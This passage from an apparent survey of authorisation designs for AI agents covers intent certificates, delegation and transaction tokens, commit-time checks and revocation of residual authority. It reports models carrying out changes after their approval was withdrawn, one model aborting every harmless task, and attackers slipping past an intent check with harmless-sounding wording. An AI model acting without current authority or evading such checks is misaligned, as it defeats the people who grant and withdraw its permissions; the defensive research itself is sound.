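The gateway therefore writes and checks the certificate, and the agent cannot change it. A certificate can remove permissions but never add them, so even a poor classifier cannot give the agent more than the company already allowed. Keeping the agent within the user's request is harder, because the certificate must also reflect that request accurately and the descriptions of what each tool does must be correct.

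The test results depended heavily on the certificate. In one test, the researchers wrote 176 artificial tasks, 74 of them hostile or ambiguous, and supplied the correct certificates themselves. In all 74, either an unneeded high-risk tool stayed in view or an unrequested action began when there was no certificate, but neither happened with correct certificates.

Language models were much worse at writing certificates. Three open-weight models identified the class of action correctly in 73 to 85 per cent of cases, but the resource limits in only 18 to 58 per cent. The model that did best on the limits also marked 86 per cent of high-risk requests for immediate execution, and the gateway would have had to override those decisions.

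The researchers then ran 306 trials in which the models wrote the certificates and planned the calls. In the 198 hostile or ambiguous trials, the gateway accepted 40 drafts that did not match the request but completed no unsafe action. It also completed none of the 108 ordinary tasks. Of those, 36 ended as drafts awaiting review, and 67 failed because the model's call was malformed. The absence of unsafe actions is weak evidence of safety, since the gateway completed no ordinary tasks either. The 40 mismatched drafts are more informative, because a tired reviewer might approve them.

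In 24 of the 40 failures, the agent asked for more than the user had, and the certificate's limits were missing or too weak to stop it. Rescoring the same logs with stricter rules for limits eliminated all 40 failures, but it also reduced the number of useful drafts for ordinary tasks from 36 to 15. The researchers wrote the stricter rules after studying these failures, so the rules may do less well on new tasks.

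### The original request in every delegation

A certificate narrows one request at a time, whereas *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) tracks a request's purpose along a chain of agents. Its setting is the American federal government, where one agency's agent might pass a benefits case to a contractor's agent. That agent queries a medical database and sends the result to a third agent, which recommends a decision. If the recommendation is wrong, an investigator needs to know who authorised each step and whether the agents kept to the citizen's original request.

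In Patil's design, a central service issues every delegation token. The service makes its decisions with fixed code, and agents cannot sign tokens themselves. Each token names the sending and receiving agents and holds the permitted actions, a description of the task, the policies that apply, an expiry time and a hash of the parent token. For token τᵢ with permitted actions σᵢ, the next token must satisfy

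$$\sigma_{i+1} \subseteq \sigma_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad h_{i+1} = H(\tau_i)$$

where *H* is the hash function and *h* the parent hash stored in the token. The first condition stops an agent from passing on more authority than it received. The second lets an investigator trace any action back to the person who started the chain.

An agent that wants to delegate describes the subtask. The service compares this description with the original request and not just with the previous step, so that small changes at each step do not become the new standard. The comparison has three parts:

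1. The service rejects descriptions with suspicious words such as "exfiltrate".
2. A small language model judges whether the subtask contradicts the original request.
3. If the model finds a contradiction, the service overrules it when the description has words typical of ordinary work, such as "verify" or "calculate", and no suspicious ones. The model tends to mistake a change of topic for a contradiction.

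Two fixed checks apply once the agent starts work. A proxy compares each call with a list of permitted calls, and a validator blocks types of output that the task does not allow.

An attacker can largely evade the intent check by choosing harmless-sounding words. In a test with carefully reworded malicious subtasks, it caught only 3 of 23. On Patil's benchmark of 516 scenarios, the full system caught all 150 attacks and blocked none of the 366 legitimate tasks. The two fixed checks did just as well without the intent check, which caught only 20 attacks when it used an untrained model. Patil designed both the system and the benchmark, and acknowledges building the attack categories so that at least one of the checks could catch them. The fixed checks also stopped 45 attacks of other kinds, such as manipulated web addresses.

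Training the model on 190 examples from government work raised its detection rate on malicious descriptions from 1.7 to 88.3 per cent. The trained model also wrongly flagged 12.3 per cent of harmless descriptions before the third part of the check corrected these errors. On this evidence, comparing descriptions of intent adds little protection to a good list of permitted calls. The stored request and the parent hashes seem more useful to an investigator after something has gone wrong.

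### Chain context for every service

*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) addresses the problem from the side of the services that agents call. Transaction tokens are short-lived signed tokens that travel with a request from one service to the next inside an organisation's network, so that a database several calls away can identify whom it is working for. A single token service issues them for the whole network.

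Raut adds a block of data that identifies the agent that started the chain and the most recent one, and counts the steps between agents. The block can also include the lowest assurance level (a rating that the organisation gives its agents) of any agent so far.

Before an agent calls another service, it should ask for a replacement token. The token service keeps the same user, starting agent and transaction identifier, records the new agent as the most recent one, and adds one to the count. It may narrow the permissions but not widen them. The software around the language model handles the tokens independently of the model's output, so a malicious instruction in a document cannot alter a token simply by changing what the model writes.

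Each service can then use this context in its own rules. A payroll database, for example, could answer a direct request from an employee but refuse the same request from an agent three steps down a chain. The token service's log also lets an investigator list everything a transaction reached.

None of the added fields records the chain's purpose. They would show the payroll database that an agent was making the request, and on whose behalf, but not that the user had said "search but do not buy". Raut's document is a specification, so it has no test results to compare with those of the other two designs.

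### Which record would connect steps 1 to 5

At 15:00 in the purchasing example, the company needs a record that connects the five actions under approval A and leaves out the 900 euro payment.

| Record | What it would connect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Intent certificate | The purchasing agent's own actions under one request | The sub-agent's payments, which need another certificate |
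| Delegation token | Steps 1 to 5, through the parent hashes | The cancelled order |
| Transaction token | Calls within one transaction on the company's network | What happens at the bank, and later transactions in the same task |
| Payment mandate | The deposit and the midnight payment | The supplier record and the drawings |

The delegation token works best. The purchasing agent's token would include the manager's request, and the sub-agent's token would include the hash of the purchasing agent's token. The 900 euro payment would have a token from a different chain, which starts with approval B. This works only if the sub-agent presents the right token for each payment and the company keeps that token with the payment record.

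The certificate is less suitable because the gateway's prototype ties it to one access key. The sub-agent has its own key, and its instructions come from another agent, which the gateway does not accept as a source of authority. The paper also recommends separate certificates for the stages of a longer task. If a user asks an agent to find duplicate records and then delete one that the user approves, the gateway issues one certificate for the search and another for the deletion. This sensibly limits what the agent can do at any moment, but it divides the record of one purpose among several certificates, so the company would need a common identifier to link them.

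Transaction tokens have such an identifier, but they are designed for calls in which each service waits for the next one's reply. The purchasing task would probably consist of many such transactions, so each call would also need to carry the label of its approval.

None of these records includes the cancelled order, because the budgeting agent acted in a separate chain. Patil lists influence between chains without a formal delegation as an open problem, but proposes a partial remedy. When one chain changes data that another reads, the central service is notified and rechecks the second chain's purpose and permissions. In a test of 50 combinations of chains, this raised the number that were safe from 45 to 50. Here the recheck would find nothing wrong, because cancelling orders when money is short is the budgeting agent's job. But if the service logged the notification, the company would have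 a record linking the deposit to the cancellation.

None of the records would have shown that approval A was wrong. The manager wanted to take on the supplier and the agents were doing that, so every comparison of purpose would have passed. The error was in a fact about a bank account, and none of these designs records the evidence behind an approval.

Zhou and Zhang come closer by proposing to link each claim to its source and record what that source is entitled to settle. For example, a trusted directory may settle which address belongs to Alice, but a document containing an instruction to copy Bob in cannot make Bob a permitted recipient. The company could likewise decide that a registry extract settles whether a supplier exists, but that only a bank can settle who owns an account. The software would then have refused the deposit because the claim about the account did not come from a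 bank. But, as with the confirmation step in a task-based workflow, somebody would have had to think of the rule beforehand.

The drawings are a more promising case. If the manager asked the agent only to register the supplier and spend up to 20,000 euros, a certificate that accurately recorded this request would not have covered emailing the drawings. The gateway would have blocked the email or checked with the manager. This could have kept the drawings in the company even while everyone still believed the bank details were genuine. Unlike POLAR's rule against all outside effects, the certificate would also let the agent send drawings when a manager had asked for that.

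### Objections to relying on recorded intent

Inferred intent is a guess. Patil gives eight task descriptions that fit both a harmless and a harmful purpose. For example, "Coordinate benefits information with partner agencies" could describe normal processing or an unauthorised disclosure. The list of suspicious words caught none of the eight, and the trained model classified six as neutral. Patil argues, partly by analogy with a theorem about computer programs, that no fixed procedure can classify the intent of ordinary language without errors, but concedes that the analogy is not a proof. The examples are convincing without it, because their wording alone does not show which purpose was intended.

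*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* argues that a guess that can only remove permissions cannot give an agent new power. That is true, but the existing permissions were already too broad, which is why the company wanted the certificate. If the classifier misses a 500-euro limit, the agent can still propose to spend the full 20,000. For payments and disclosures, it seems better to have a person confirm a few exact fields, such as the payee, the amount and the recipients, so that the record of those fields is no longer a guess.

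Even an accurately recorded purpose may permit too much. "Take on this supplier" could cover most of what a purchasing department does. Amount limits and short expiry times help, but Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent can still choose a plan that needs more access than the task does. An agent preparing a report might process approved records on the company's own computers, or send a larger dataset to an outside analysis service. If it chooses the outside service, its plan requires sending the data, so a system that grants only necessary permissions will allow it.

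Their remedy is to compare plans before granting anything. The agent looks for a plan π such that

$$\pi \in \Pi_q(g) \qquad\text{and}\qquad A(\pi) \subseteq G$$

where Π_q(g) is the set of plans that achieve goal *g* to at least quality *q*, *A*(π) is the set of permissions that the plan needs, and *G* is the set already granted. If no such plan exists, the agent can ask for a specific extension or offer a more modest result. This answers much of the objection when two plans give equally good results and one plainly discloses less. Sometimes, as Zhou and Zhang acknowledge, one plan reads sensitive files locally and the other sends less sensitive data outside, and neither is better under every policy.

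Another objection is that permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result. Suppose an agent may read the company's price agreement with one supplier and email another supplier to ask for a quotation. Both steps serve the purpose of getting a good price. But if the agent puts the first supplier's prices in the email, it discloses them to a competitor. Patil acknowledges that a list of permitted calls cannot detect the misuse of a permitted call, and that the output check covers the type of output but not its meaning.

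Some of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey therefore check the history of a task as well as the next call. They record calls, messages or data flows, and reject combinations that a rule forbids. This would catch the price disclosure if somebody had written a rule against it and the monitor could observe both steps, but it would miss combinations that nobody had anticipated.

Totals are easier to control. An agent can reserve part of a shared limit before it spends anything, and if the system checks and reserves the amount in one indivisible step, two agents cannot both claim the last 2,000 euros. Spending limits should probably work this way even in a company that records no intent.

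### When the task changes midway

Suppose that at 11:00 the manager writes that the company only wants a quotation for now. The gateway can issue a narrower certificate for the new message, but it must also revoke the old one, because the agent could otherwise use it until it expires. The sub-agent's delegation token still includes the wording from 09:00, so the central service would have to revoke it and issue another. The bank has a scheduled payment and has not been told about either change. Zhou and Zhang suggest recording, with each operation, the version of the grant that authorised it. This helps only if somebody compares that version with the current one before the payment commits.

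The agent may also need to widen the task, for example by adding a second supplier or a new recipient for a document. Zhou and Zhang distinguish choosing among options the grant already allows, which requires only suitable evidence, from extending the grant, which requires someone with the authority to do so. Limiting a source to answering "yes" or "no" does not give it that authority. If the agent checks a document to see whether a draft is approved for release, a "yes" may be enough to send confidential data out of the company.

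Approvals can also change as agents summarise them for one another. For example, "The manager approved sending the report to this client" may become "the manager approved sending the report", which would allow any recipient. A link back to the original message would let software check the original limit on recipients. The open problems Zhou and Zhang list include maintaining such links when an agent merges or rewrites claims from several sources.

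The tools may change while the purpose stays the same. A document converter might start sending files to an outside service without changing its name or inputs. Every record of intent would still match, but the user would have approved something different. Zhou and Zhang propose effect contracts, which describe the data a tool uses, where it sends that data and what it alters. Comparing the contracts of two versions could show that the existing approval no longer covers the tool. For services whose code the company cannot inspect, they suggest trial runs in isolation and monitoring outgoing data, though either could miss an occasional effect.

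If the outcome of the deposit is still unknown when the task changes, the system must also decide whether to release the reserved 6,000 euros. Releasing the money might let another agent spend what the bank has already paid out, while holding it indefinitely would block legitimate work. Some services can report the outcome of a request, some can cancel it, and some can only detect a duplicate. Zhou and Zhang leave open what a system can guarantee when one task uses several services that differ in these abilities.

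Ordinary tests would miss much of this. A successful run does not reveal excess permissions that the agent did not use, and most runs do not include a timeout or a change of mind at the wrong moment. Zhou and Zhang propose tests that change the grant partway through and inject faults such as timeouts. The tests would count the unauthorised effects that occurred, those that remained possible, and the legitimate plans that the system wrongly refused.

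### Where the standards stand

Emerging standards deal with identity better than with purpose. According to Zhou and Zhang, the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol and the Agent-to-Agent protocol cover authentication and broad permissions. The systems that tie authority to a particular operation are still mainly research systems.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. Patil reports that it was still collecting public comments when *SentinelAgent* appeared. Patil matched 20 controls from NIST's existing security catalogue to chains of agents, and treats departures from the original intent as something to look for in audit reviews and insider-threat monitoring. NIST has not issued Patil's interpretation of the catalogue as guidance.

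Raut's proposal reached version 03 at the IETF in October 2026. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that lapses after at most six months, and this version will expire on 4 May 2027 unless a new one replaces it. Its intended status is informational, so it would not be an internet standard even if the IETF published it in that form. It applies within a single organisation's network, so the company and its bank would still have to agree separately on which records the bank accepts and when it checks them.

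## Checking authority again when the action takes effect

A bank that accepts a company's authorisation records must also decide when to check them. If it checks the sub-agent's grant when the sub-agent schedules a payment, the result may be out of date when the payment goes out at midnight. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a program acts on a check after the condition it checked has changed. Ordinary software often avoids the flaw by combining the check and the action in a single uninterruptible step.

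Checking authority again when an action takes effect is harder with agents. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), an early study of flaws in agents that arise when conditions change between a check and the action relying on it, points out that an agent plans afresh for each prompt and mixes its tool calls with reasoning in ordinary language. Lilienthal and Hong combined prompt rewriting, monitoring for changes, and merging tools. According to a review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), this combination reduced the rate of such flaws from 12 to 8 per cent on a set of 66 tasks.

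Commit-time authorisation, which Santos-Grueiro proposed in July 2026, puts the decisive check in the service that makes the lasting change. The service makes the change only if a complete justification for it holds at that moment, regardless of what the agent read earlier.

### Five parts of a justification

The agent sends its request with one or more candidate justifications, each a bundle of signed claims from the people or systems responsible for the relevant facts. A monitor called CommitGate looks for a bundle that passes every test, and the service repeats the tests as it makes the change.

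| Part | What it must establish | Example: the midnight payment |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The permission is still live | Nobody has withdrawn approval A |
| Premises | The facts behind the permission still hold | The supplier's details have not changed |
| Dependencies | The necessary earlier steps are complete | The supplier record exists |
| Binding | The justification names this exact effect | 2,000 euros to this account |
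| Eligible path | The line of work behind the request is still active | Nobody has cancelled the task |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding. Whoever writes the policy decides which of the other parts a given kind of effect needs. Let σ be the current state of the world, *c* the proposed effect and 𝒞 the set of candidate justifications. In simplified notation, the effect is authorised when

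$$\exists J \in \mathcal{C}:\quad G_J(\sigma,c) \wedge P_J(\sigma) \wedge D_J(\sigma) \wedge B_J(c) \wedge E_J(\sigma)$$

The letters stand for the five parts in the order of the table. A part the policy does not require counts as passed. In words, at least one justification *J* must pass all the tests by itself.

When several approvals exist, at least one must meet every condition by itself. Suppose approval 3 permits a change to a ticket at version 7. Somebody then edits the ticket, which becomes version 8. Approval 4 permits the same change at version 8, but the approver later withdraws it. Approval 3 is still live, but it covers only the old version. A system that checked each condition separately would find a live approval (approval 3) and a match for the current version (approval 4), and would make a change that neither approval permits.

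CommitGate rejects the mixture because the claims come from different bundles. If the approver reinstated approval 4, CommitGate would accept that approval's own bundle and still reject the mixture. Santos-Grueiro found such mixing only in cases he constructed, but it could easily happen at the purchasing company. After 15:00 the sub-agent still has a live grant under approval B, and the wrong supplier is still on file. A bank that checked separately whether the sub-agent may pay and whether the payee exists could let the midnight payment through.

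### Joining the check to the change

Checking authority just before a change still leaves a gap between the check and the change. Santos-Grueiro ran 24 cases, half of them unauthorised, against four arrangements on three test services. With no check, the services made all 12 unauthorised changes. With a recheck of only the record to be changed, they made nine. They made none when they performed the full check in the same step as the change, whether or not CommitGate ran first. Both of these arrangements allowed all 12 authorised changes.

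The service's own check therefore provided the safety in this test. CommitGate is necessary when a service leaves some of the checks to it. Otherwise, it is mainly useful for refusing requests early when they would fail anyway and for reporting which evidence is missing.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured the effect of the gap between check and write, using a database that checked authorisation with a separate service before each write. When they deliberately placed authorisation changes in the gap, 9.1 per cent of all trials, many of which involved no revocation, ended in an unsafe write. When the changes arrived at random times, at most 0.5 per cent did. A company might accept that risk for a comment on a ticket but not for a large payment.

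When one service holds the approvals and another makes the change, checking the approval and making the change are hard to combine in a single step. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a reservation, which is a single-use permission for one exact change with an expiry time. The other service uses up the reservation in the same step as it makes the change. The drawback is that the change can still happen after somebody revokes the approval. If a reservation lasts for a time τ and each service's clock is within ε of a common time, the change may occur up to τ + 2ε after the reservation is issued.

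If the bank obtained a reservation when the sub-agent scheduled the payment and kept it until midnight, the withdrawal of authority at 15:00 would have no effect. The bank would need to wait until immediately before it pays, then request a reservation that lasts a few seconds.

### What the security advisories have in common

The 17 security advisories that Santos-Grueiro collected concern three products that run commands for their users: OpenClaw (13), Cursor (two) and Claude Code (two). In 12 of them, the approval did not cover what the product did, so checking again whether the approval was still in force would not have helped. For example, according to GitLab's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026), OpenClaw trimmed spaces from the command it used to identify an approval but ran the untrimmed version. A program whose name ended in a space could therefore run in place of the one the approver saw.

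The other five approvals stayed in force after something changed. GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) describes the case of the rewritten script, where the command stayed the same, so comparing commands could not reveal the change. The approval needed to be conditional on the script's contents.

Santos-Grueiro compared each vendor's fix with his own scheme. In 14 of the 17 cases, the fix checks something that every commit-time policy requires, such as the exact arguments of a command. In the other three, somebody would have had to declare the relevant fact as a premise. He chose only advisories with a published fix and a clear mismatch between approval and effect, so the counts do not show how often such failures occur.

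### Five models and a changed approval

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice when an approval changes during their work. Five models each carried out 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change on a test service. Their instructions allowed the change only while the approval and its conditions held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact behind it. Some runs gave the agent no signal, some included a notice with the result of a preparatory step, and others offered a tool to check the current status. The table shows how many unprotected runs completed the task without authority.

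| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because Anthropic's interface refused the others under a cybersecurity rule that also catches harmless security work.

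The first column partly reflects the design of the test. When the owner withdrew the approval itself, the agent could not detect this with its ordinary tools, so any agent that finished the task did so without authority. But agents could have detected 14 of the 36 changes with those tools, and the four models with complete runs still went ahead without authority in 8 to 13 of those 14 cases.

Notices helped every model, but they helped Qwen least, mainly because it often sent the final request together with the preparatory one, before a notice could arrive. The status tool helped only when an agent used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet in 12.

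Simply asking a model to judge an approval works less well than these results might suggest. In a separate test, the models had to commit or abort after seeing an explicit warning that a required fact was no longer valid. Qwen committed in 207 of 215 such cases. GPT-5.6 Sol committed in only four, but it aborted all 54 harmless tasks, saying it needed to check again, which the test did not allow.

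A company that measures only task success would miss agents acting after their permission is revoked. Santos-Grueiro revoked the agent's permission just before its first change on three tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of the τ²-bench customer-service tests. Four of the models still completed every run, and the benchmark's official scorer gave them full marks.

### Publishing code and resuming after approval

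A more realistic trial used OpenHands, a platform for coding agents. The agents fixed old bugs in Requests, a Python library, and then published the result to a production repository. After an agent had read the approval, Santos-Grueiro revoked it without telling the agent. One version of the publishing service checked only that the repository was in the expected state, and another also checked the approval.

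GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet tried to publish revoked changes 12 times under the resource-only check, and all 12 reached production. The service that checked the grant let no revoked changes through and accepted all 12 publications when the approval still stood. After a silent revocation and a refusal, the agents published to a separately approved test environment in 11 runs, as instructed, and stopped in the other. The code passed its tests every time, including when its publication was unauthorised. Qwen and Gemma published anything in only 2 of 32 runs, so their results provide little evidence about revocation.

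LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, can pause an agent until a person approves its next tool call. It retrieves the relevant state when the model makes the request, accepts the approval later and then runs the call without checking that state again. In scripted tests, its standard approval path made 14 changes, eight of them without authority. With CommitGate and a ticket service that checked each change, only writes with a current approval for that exact change went through. The integration took 187 lines of code.

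When models chose the tools themselves, LangChain's standard path made all 28 changes whose approval had gone out of date, and the protected path refused all 28. After these refusals, the four larger models read the ticket again, then made 19 authorised changes and no unauthorised ones.

One failure occurred without outside interference. All five models put two changes to the same ticket into one message, and a person approved both for version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the approval for the second no longer applied, but LangChain's standard path made the second change anyway. Refusing the second change is correct under the policy, though an approver who saw both together may well have meant to allow both.

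### Delay and proofs

CommitGate added an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the median time to admit a request, compared with software that made the same checks directly. The whole exchange, including a reservation, took roughly 50 milliseconds, which hardly matters for a supplier payment.

Competition for the same record can be a bigger obstacle. When 16 workers tried to change one record at once, only one succeeded, because its change advanced the version and invalidated the other 15 justifications. Workers changing different records did not conflict. A company that tied every payment to the version of one shared budget record would therefore refuse many good payments at busy times.

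Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify a model of the scheme. The main theorem establishes that each effect had a complete justification when it committed, provided that:

- every protected change goes through the checking service;
- the check and the change form one indivisible step.

The conclusion that the effect was truly authorised also requires the policy to include every fact that matters. The protection against mixed approvals depends on honest issuers and unique identifiers. Reservations require the clocks to stay within the stated limit. The proofs do not cover the Python programs used in the tests, recovery after a crash, or changes to the policy.

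Lean also checked counterexamples that show why some of these conditions are necessary. In one, the policy omits a relevant fact, and the service makes a forbidden change even though its check is indivisible. The purchasing company's approval rule has a similar gap because it never required proof from the bank.

### The purchasing example at midnight

If the manager withdraws approval A at 15:00 and the bank checks the full justification at midnight, the bank refuses the 2,000 euro payment. This works even if nobody at the company knows the payment exists, which is a considerable advantage over cancelling pending actions one by one. The 900 euro payment is unaffected because approval B fully justifies it on its own.

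The deposit would still have gone through, because all five parts of its justification seemed to hold until the bank check at 15:00.

The bank's refusal at midnight should also include its reason. Zheng and colleagues found that after a service had correctly blocked a change, agents tried it again in 48.2 per cent of cases when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a copy of the data that might be out of date. They did so in 1.6 per cent of cases when they were told which condition had failed and its current value. A message that approval A is no longer valid is therefore better than a generic payment error, though the bank must keep checking either way.

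Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, use a similar example, in which an application approves marking an invoice as paid and the company then blocks the vendor. They add that a check of the request can miss side effects, because the approved update may trigger an automatic database rule, such as one that creates a notification nobody approved. Their system, EffectMatch, runs the update without committing it, lists what changed, and commits only if the list matches the approval. In tests on 12 business tasks, it rejected the mismatches in all 39 combinations of task and injected fault and allowed every clean run.

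This would suit the supplier record, because the accounts database can hold the change open while EffectMatch inspects it. The effects of an email or a payment to an outside bank usually can't be previewed this way.

### Choosing the premises

If the registry extract had been declared as a premise of approval A and the registry had corrected it before the deposit, the service would have detected that the premise no longer held and refused the payment. The declaration would also be useful at 15:00, because the company could mark the extract as unreliable and block every pending action that cited it, including actions under other managers' approvals. Withdrawing approval A alone would not block the actions under those other approvals.

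The 6,000 euros would have been saved only if the deposit had required a different premise, a bank's confirmation of who owned the account. CommitGate could enforce that requirement, because it accepts each kind of claim only from issuers the policy trusts to make it. It would have stopped the deposit because the confirmation was missing, and the agent could then have asked for it.

The company could still adopt this rule at 15:00. Pending payments to other suppliers would then have to wait for a bank's confirmation, even if nobody had yet found a fault in their approvals. Similarly, when Santos-Grueiro added a required review to a policy, CommitGate stopped accepting the old justification but accepted a complete new one.

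Adding premises can also block valid operations. Zheng and colleagues tested 16 kinds of operation on a database while other programs made harmless changes. A check that reacted to any change in the system blocked all the operations, and one that reacted to any new version of the relevant record blocked 80 per cent. A check on only the facts that mattered blocked none. For the purchasing company, "this account belongs to this supplier" is a better premise than "the extract has not changed", which would stop the payment if the supplier had a new telephone number.

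Zheng and colleagues also tested the narrow check against five hazards that nobody had declared, including an approval that expired after the agent read it, and the check missed all five. When models reported which version they had seen, some wrote the wrong number. That number occasionally matched the newer version, and 4.9 per cent of decisions led to unsafe changes. There were no unsafe changes when the software around the model recorded the version instead.

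An intermediate option is to number the states of an agent's authority. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), this number advances only when the agent's effective permissions change, and a service rejects any request with an old number. A review that leaves the permissions unchanged therefore does not interrupt the agent. However, a false registry extract would not change the number unless somebody reduced the agent's permissions because of it.

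If a service refuses actions too often, people may weaken the protection. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that frequent requests for approval cause fatigue and lead people to grant broad approvals that the system remembers. A manager who has to reapprove a payment whenever a supplier edits its address will probably look for a way to approve everything at once.

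An outside test shows how much the monitor's effectiveness depends on what its policy includes. Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, reimplemented Santos-Grueiro's monitor, called CommitGuard in an earlier version of his paper, and ran it on 2,560 attacks from the test suite of CONTINUITY, a competing system. The reimplementation let 44.5 per cent of the invalid effects through. Shu's own system let 25 per cent through. CONTINUITY let none through, but it was being tested on its own suite. Santos-Grueiro objects that the reimplementation used a different policy and service, and that the suite tests facts outside his scheme. Both points support Shu's conclusion that a check cannot enforce facts it does not represent.

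### When a service does not take part

The midnight refusal works only if the bank checks the company's grants, which an ordinary bank has little reason to do. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) gives two ways to make a permit reliable. Either one trusted system checks the permit, uses it up and produces the irreversible effect in a single transaction, or the recipient itself redeems the permit before acting. The company cannot include an outside bank's payment in its own transaction, so a full guarantee requires the bank's cooperation.

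The company could keep scheduled payments in its own queue and send each one to the bank only when it falls due. Just before midnight, the company's software would check approval A, find it withdrawn, and not send the payment instruction. The time in which a withdrawal could be missed would shrink from hours to the moment between the last check and the bank's acceptance. This does not help with instructions that the bank has already accepted, or with work that other providers have queued or passed on.

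Only the queue's software must also be able to instruct the bank, because a sub-agent with its own bank login could bypass the queue. *Guarded Commits* (2026), a related design for human approvals, notes that its protection similarly depends on sending each action through an adapter that confines the credentials.

The same arrangement works for the drawings, since the company can make its mail server check the grant before sending them. But using it for payments means the company takes over scheduling from a bank that already does it reliably, and if the company's queue fails at midnight, honest suppliers go unpaid too.

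## Ending what a withdrawn authority can still do

Suppose the bank schedules payments itself and never checks the company's grants again. At 15:00 the company cancels the purchasing task, revokes both agents' tokens and shuts down the programs that run them. All three operations succeed, but the bank still sends the 2,000 euros at midnight.

Shutting down the programs and cancelling the task affect only the company's own software, and revoking the tokens only prevents new instructions. The payment is already in the bank's schedule. This scheduled payment is residual authority, because it can still take effect under approval A after the company has withdrawn A.

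Zhu and Wang list many other places where authority can remain, including timers, retries, reservations and credentials that an agent obtained with an earlier credential. Even a revoked token may keep working at a service that validates tokens without contacting another system. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, consider such a token extremely hard or even impossible to revoke.

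### What agent protocols promise

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), which agents use to hand tasks to one another, both let a client cancel a long-running task. According to Zhu and Wang, neither guarantees that the work behind the task has stopped. MCP treats cancellation as a change in the task's status that may take time to spread, and A2A defines it as an attempt to cancel.

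That is a reasonable guarantee for a protocol, since the remote system may already be unable to stop the task when the request arrives. The system can discard a task that is only proposed. But an accepted task may already have queued a job, a running task may have passed credentials to other agents, and a task about to finish may commit its effect before the cancellation arrives. Zhu and Wang also cite *Stop Means Stop*, a study of agent frameworks that found work continuing after cancellations and timeouts.

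A successful reply to a cancellation request is weak evidence that the midnight payment won't happen. The company has to work out first which grants are still valid without approval A, and then whether anything already sent under A can still act. The order matters because if the company doesn't know what else supports a piece of work, it will stop too much or too little.

### Which grants survive

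Suppose a purchasing agent and a maintenance agent each give a payment agent the right to pay freight bills, and the payment agent passes that right on to a freight company's agent. If the purchasing agent withdraws its delegation, the payment agent and the freight company's agent should both keep the right, because the maintenance agent's delegation is still in force.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, turn this into an exact rule. They draw the delegations as a graph *G*, with an arrow, or edge, for each delegation. An agent has authority if at least one path of valid delegations leads to it from a trusted starting point. Withdrawing edge *e* should remove the authority of exactly these agents:

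$$T(e) = \text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\})$$

Software can find the agents that were reachable only through the withdrawn delegation, *e*, by searching the delegation graph twice, once with *e* and once without it. They are the agents found in the first search but not the second.

Simpler methods can revoke too much or too little. Revoking everything below the withdrawn delegation would stop the payment agent and the freight company's agent, although both have other support. If there were no maintenance agent, both should lose the right, but revoking it only within the company's own systems would miss the freight company's agent.

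Each graph has to cover only one permission. In the purchasing example, the sub-agent may make payments under approvals A and B. If the company drew a single graph for "payments", the sub-agent would still be reachable through B, and the rule would let it keep paying the wrong supplier. VERA's rule also doesn't depend on the order in which people made the grants, unlike the rule of Griffiths and Wade. An agent can therefore keep a right that its grantor was able to pass on at the time only because of the approval that has since been withdrawn.

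When a company withdraws several delegations at once, its software must remove them all before it searches for agents that have lost their authority, or update the graph after each withdrawal. Suppose the company finds that the purchasing agent and the maintenance agent both relied on a bad document. If it checks each delegation separately against the original graph, the payment agent appears unaffected each time because the other delegation seems to support it. Removing both delegations cuts it off. Liu and colleagues tested 39,991 sets of two to four withdrawals on random graphs, and combining the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21 per cent of cases.

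VERA also lets another organisation check which agents keep their authority without seeing the whole graph. The issuer supplies a signed path for every agent that keeps its authority. For every agent that loses it, the issuer supplies that agent's signed list of all the delegations it has accepted. Without this list, a dishonest issuer could leave out a valid delegation and make it appear that an agent had lost authority it still holds. The verifier rejected all 40 attempts to do this. For 2,000 agents, finding the affected ones took about 2 milliseconds and checking the proof took less than half a second.

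The main test used 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a toolkit for building agent workflows. In 13 of them, an agent had more than one source of authority. Liu and colleagues ran each combination 20 times, then withdrew delegations from the recorded runs.

| Method | Agents with another source that kept working | Withdrawals with the right result |
|---|---|---|
| VERA | 320 of 320 | 1,960 of 1,960 |
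| Revoke everything below | 0 of 320 | 35.7 per cent |
| Revoke within one organisation | Not reported | 49.0 per cent |

VERA's perfect score proves little, because the test defines the correct result by the same rule VERA follows. The other methods' failures are more informative, though how often they fail depends on workflows that the researchers wrote themselves.

The rule assumes that any one path is enough. If a payment needs two approvals, the company needs a different rule, because losing either approval should stop the payment. VERA also determines who should lose authority without delivering that decision, so somebody still has to tell the bank.

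### Why a list of current permissions is not enough

*ResidualAuth* explains why a system needs the individual delegations to revoke authority correctly. In its data export example, two delegation histories give an agent the same current permission, but the same revocation stops the export in only one of them.

The paper defines what a system must remember about a history *h* by looking at everything that could validly happen next:

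$$\rho(h) = \{z : hz \text{ is valid}\}$$

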